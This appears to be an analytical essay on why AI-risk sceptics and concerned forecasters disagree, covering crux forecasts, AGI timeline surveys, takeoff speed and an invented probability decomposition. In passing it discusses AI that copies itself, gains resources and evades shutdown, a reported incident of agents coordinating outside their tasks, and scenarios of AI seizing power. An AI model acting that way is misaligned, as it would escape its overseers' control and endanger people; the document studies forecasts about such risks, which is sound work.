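Misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's best arguments well. Such projects often leave views largely unchanged in other fields too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had done joint studies with their opponents said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated.

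The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers might change people's estimates of the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues then collected forecasts on the most promising ones, six of which are in the table. For the last column, they paired every sceptic with every concerned participant, calculated how much each pair's disagreement would be expected to change once both learned the answer, and took the median.

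| Event | Chance that it happens (concerned / sceptics) | Risk of catastrophe if it does (concerned / sceptics) | Expected change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | −5.4% |
| The compute needed for a leading benchmark result falls 100-fold within a month, by 2030 | 15% / 2% | 32% / 0.3% | −1.4% |
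| AI writes and deploys better AI without being asked, by 2030 | 10% / 2% | 30% / 0.21% | −1.6% |
| American growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.1% | −0.1% |
| World output grows by more than 15% in one year, by 2070 | 43% / 2% | 26% / 0.5% | +5.3% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates by 2030 | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% | +10.3% |

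Even the best question, whether evaluators would find that AI can copy itself and evade shutdown, would remove only about a twentieth of the disagreement. In the median pair for that question, the sceptic started at 0.2% and the concerned participant at 22.9%. If evaluators found these abilities, the sceptic would rise only to 0.22% and the concerned participant to 30.5%, widening the gap. If evaluators didn't find them, the concerned participant would fall to 19.4% and the sceptic would barely move. Both considered this second outcome more likely, so on average the gap would shrink by about one percentage point.

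Part of the reason is arithmetic, since someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to seeing evidence that raises the estimate to 1%. Sceptics therefore had to expect small changes in their estimates. They said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory. The 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated outside their tasks was such a demonstration, but it doesn't settle the question about evaluators, which also requires AI to be able to gain resources and survive attempts to shut it down.

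Two of the questions bear directly on takeoff speed. A 100-fold gain in efficiency within a month would look much like a software intelligence explosion. If it happened, the median sceptic would triple their estimate of the probability of catastrophe to 0.3%, which is still about 100 times lower than the median concerned participant's. The question about world output sets a bar slightly below Christiano's economic test for a slow takeoff. The two groups' estimates of whether that bar would be met did not overlap. The lowest among the concerned was 15%, and the highest among the sceptics was 11.2%. Even if the sceptics accepted that such growth would happen, their median estimate of catastrophe would rise only to 0.5%.

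Participants disagreed about whether very fast growth would be a bad sign. Ten of the 22 thought it would mean a higher risk, and eight thought it would mean a lower one, some because they took it as evidence that people could control very powerful AI. So although the two groups expected different speeds, agreeing on speed would still have left them far apart on catastrophe. These results are weaker evidence about how power would be divided, because a small committee could rule the world without anything happening that Rosenberg and colleagues would count as a catastrophe. Participants also made many of the forecasts quickly, spending about ten minutes on each.

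### More agreement about whether than about when

The groups were much closer on some long-term questions. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a very large fall in well-being. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that such an outcome would occur within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%.

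The two groups differed mainly about timing. The concerned group gave such an outcome a 35% chance of happening before 2100, 3% in the following century and 1% in the rest of the period. The sceptics' figures were 7.6%, 12% and 20%. The concerned group's median estimate of the year when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

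Sceptics argued that AI that is better than people at nearly all mental work could still need another 350 years or more to displace them, because the last few per cent of tasks might still require people, robots would improve more slowly than software, and AI might run short of useful data. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop such AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group. Their arguments are mostly reasons to expect AI to spread slowly or reach a limit in its capabilities. The groups also disagreed about alignment. Concerned participants thought many goals would lead an advanced AI to seek resources and remove human opposition, while sceptics saw no strong reason to expect dangerous goals more than harmless ones.

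One concerned participant, asked for the sceptics' best arguments, said gradual progress could protect people. If many AI systems were nearly as capable as the best one, some would have an interest in stopping it from, say, breaking into military computers, and might prefer to uphold existing social and economic systems. This is the common view that a slow takeoff preserves a multipolar world.

### Dates and speeds in 2026

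The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from April and May 2026 for artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the survey, an AI system counts as AGI if it is on sale, outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour.

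The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, which implies roughly a 20% overall chance of AGI by 2039. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median date of 2047. Both groups gave about a one-in-three chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be at least comparable to agriculture's.

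On timing, the superforecasters are slightly ahead of the experts, and both are far from the leaders of AI companies. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of those leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. They also found that only about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts. The rest came from each expert's own uncertainty, so two experts with different medians may still have forecasts that overlap widely.

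Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI much sooner. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he sees a 50% chance that by 2028 an AI will be able to do the mental tasks most people typically can. He expects "full AGI", which could also match exceptional achievements such as a new scientific theory, three to six years later. CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* says Legg was still comfortable with the 50% figure in September 2026.

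Scott Alexander helped write *AI 2027* but expects slower progress than it describes. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), he gives AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He also estimates how soon several other changes would follow its arrival.

| Change | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
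| AI is clearly smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | Not given |
| AI with its own laboratories and factories could advance technology by a century in one year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| People could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

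Alexander's median estimate of the time AI will take to surpass geniuses is shorter than his median for ordinary AI to spread through offices. If he is right, a few developers could have superhuman systems for years while most of the economy is still adopting weaker ones, and exclusive access matters most in that situation. But his estimates leave a good chance that the transition will take decades. He calls the effect of AI on AI research one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking, because nobody knows how research would progress with plentiful talent and scarce compute.

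Other scenario writers have changed their dates more than once. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the same group, moved them slightly earlier still. So the gap between scenario writers and forecasters on timing can change, and both have recently moved in the same direction.

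### Catastrophe without a fast takeoff

A 2021 survey suggests that many safety researchers' fears didn't depend on a fast takeoff. Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked leading researchers in AI safety and governance how an existential catastrophe from AI would most likely happen, assuming one occurred. On average, respondents put 16% on a single system rapidly becoming superintelligent and taking over. They put 34% on two slower scenarios that Christiano had described. In one, people gradually lose control as AI pursues easily measured goals (18%). In the other, influence-seeking AI systems spread through society and eventually seize power (16%). War and misuse received 26%, and other causes received the remaining quarter.

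The respondents could have given these figures even if they thought a fast takeoff was more dangerous. If they gave a fast takeoff a 15% chance and a slow one 85%, a catastrophe would be about 2.7 times as probable if takeoff were fast, but the slow scenarios would still account for more of the total risk because a slow takeoff was more likely. To find out which premise matters most, we need to separate how likely each kind of takeoff is from how dangerous it would be.

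### Changing one premise at a time

Here is an example with invented numbers. A scenario writer and a forecaster each estimate the chance that transformative AI arrives by 2040 and ends the division of power among humans. They multiply the chance that it arrives by the chance of losing divided power, averaged over fast and slow takeoffs:

writer: 0.80 × (0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.30) = 43%

forecaster: 0.30 × (0.15 × 0.30 + 0.85 × 0.05) = 2.6%

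The table shows what happens when one of them adopts a single premise from the other and keeps the rest.

| Premise | Writer | Forecaster | Forecaster's new total with the writer's figure | Writer's new total with the forecaster's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2040 | 80% | 30% | 7% | 16% |
| Fast takeoff, if it arrives | 60% | 15% | 6% | 29% |
| Loss of divided power, if fast | 70% | 30% | 4.4% | 24% |
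| Loss of divided power, if slow | 30% | 5% | 9% | 35% |

The forecaster's total changes most with the danger of a slow takeoff, because the forecaster thinks takeoff will probably be slow. That premise changes the writer's total least, because the writer expects a fast takeoff, and timing changes it most. Two people could therefore agree on every number in the table and still disagree about which premise contributes most to the gap, if one started from the forecaster's estimate and the other from the writer's.

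To avoid choosing a starting point, we can average each premise's effect over all 24 orders in which the forecaster could adopt the writer's four figures. Timing then accounts for about 37% of the gap and each of the other premises for roughly a fifth. These shares depend entirely on the invented numbers, but the interaction between the premises is more general. If the forecaster changes each premise alone, the four effects add up to only about 16 points of the 41-percentage-point gap. Most of the gap appears only when several premises change together, so settling a single question could leave the forecaster's estimate far below the writer's.

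The effect of takeoff speed also depends on the other premises. If the forecaster accepted the writer's 30% for a slow takeoff and kept their own 30% for a fast one, speed would make no difference. People who think gradual disempowerment is as likely as a sudden seizure of power have little reason to argue about speed.

### Do they mean the same thing?

Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Framing a question differently can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

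Definitions explain less of the difference between Legg and the expert panel. Legg's minimal AGI is much less capable than the panel's AGI, which has to beat highly skilled professionals. But Legg's full AGI would be at least as capable as the panel's, and Legg's date for it, three to six years after 2028, is still long before the panel's 2050. The panel's requirements about cost and commercial sale could explain a few years of the remaining gap, but probably not all of it.

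The panel's question is also indirect, since it asks whether most panellists will agree that AGI exists. Answers to such questions are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected *Introducing LEAP*, its first account of the panel, after critics found that the institute had misinterpreted a question asking people to predict others' judgements.

Similar doubts apply to the 2023 study. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* thought extremely bad outcomes were perhaps five times as likely as extinction, so a focus on extinction could make people look less worried than they are. The reader also asked whether AI would have "displaced" humans if people followed its good advice in their own interests. That ambiguity matters for divided power, because people in such a world might still be able to reject the advice.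 However, the gap remained when Rosenberg and colleagues used a broader definition. The concerned group put the chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years at 32%, and the sceptics put it at 1%. Sarma and colleagues likewise find that people in the same organisation, with the same data and definitions, often disagree strongly.

### Base rates, causal arguments and vivid stories

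Forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before. Sceptics in the 2023 study started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents. History supports both observations, so the disagreement is partly about which past events resemble AI.

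Each group also thought the outcome the other emphasised required too many things to happen. Sceptics pointed out that AI would have to become extremely capable, develop dangerous goals, escape control and overcome human resistance. If a catastrophe needs five steps and each has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, its probability is about 3%. One concerned participant replied that survival also needs many things to go right. If survival depends on five safeguards all holding, and each has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one fails is about 41%. The two results are almost as far apart as those of the invented writer and forecaster, although none of the probabilities used to calculate them is extreme.

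A detailed story may make a scenario writer too confident, but a forecaster who never works one out may miss a path that has no precedent. Alexander's dates suggest that someone can write a vivid scenario without treating it as the most likely future. He partly defers to other people's later timelines and leaves some probability that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

Single probabilities can also hide how little people know. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, gives the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. A forecaster who gives a low probability may be counting mainly the dangers that evidence already supports, while a scenario writer may include some that nobody can rule out. If so, they disagree partly about how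 to treat ignorance, and better evidence on takeoff speed would not resolve that part of the disagreement.

### Who answers, and how well they have done

The 2023 gap was large partly because Rosenberg and colleagues deliberately recruited people who disagreed. They chose sceptics who had given AI extinction less than a 1% chance, and concerned participants whom they expected to put existential catastrophe above 10%. By the end of the study, the concerned group's median estimate was about 170 times the sceptics'. In the institute's larger 2022 tournament, which didn't select people this way, AI experts gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 3% chance and superforecasters 0.38%, a ratio of about eight. The definitions differ slightly, but selection probably explains much of the change in the ratio.

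Social ties may also matter. Among the questions that would be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. A large fall in leading alignment researchers' risk estimates would lower the concerned group's median estimate to 6% and leave the sceptics' median unchanged. This could reflect group loyalty or a reasonable willingness to learn from people whose judgement they trust. The Forecasting Research Institute also noticed possible personality differences. Sceptics met deadlines more often and spent longer on each question, while some early reviewers guessed that the concerned were more open to new experiences. The study had 22 participants, so these are only suggestions for further research.

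Forecasters have a good record on many short-term political questions, but they have repeatedly underestimated AI. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a 2025 follow-up to the 2022 tournament found that superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7% to benchmark results that AI then achieved. Superforecasters in the tournament had expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts had expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

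Newer forecasts have had the same problem. In spring 2026, the institute asked its panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Experts and superforecasters predicted about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

This record is a good reason for forecasters to expect transformative AI sooner, and they have begun to do so. Among panellists who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts did. But the record doesn't show that the more worried side was right about everything else. In 2023, the concerned group gave a 10% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the sceptics gave 20%. Both estimates now look far too low, though the sceptics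 were closer. Neither group had expected AI solving such problems to change its estimate of the chance of catastrophe by more than a few percentage points.

In the invented example, a forecaster who accepted the writer's date for transformative AI would raise their estimate of the chance of losing divided power from 2.6% to 7%. To raise it much further, they would also have to change one of the other premises, and success on benchmarks is much weaker evidence about those than about the date.
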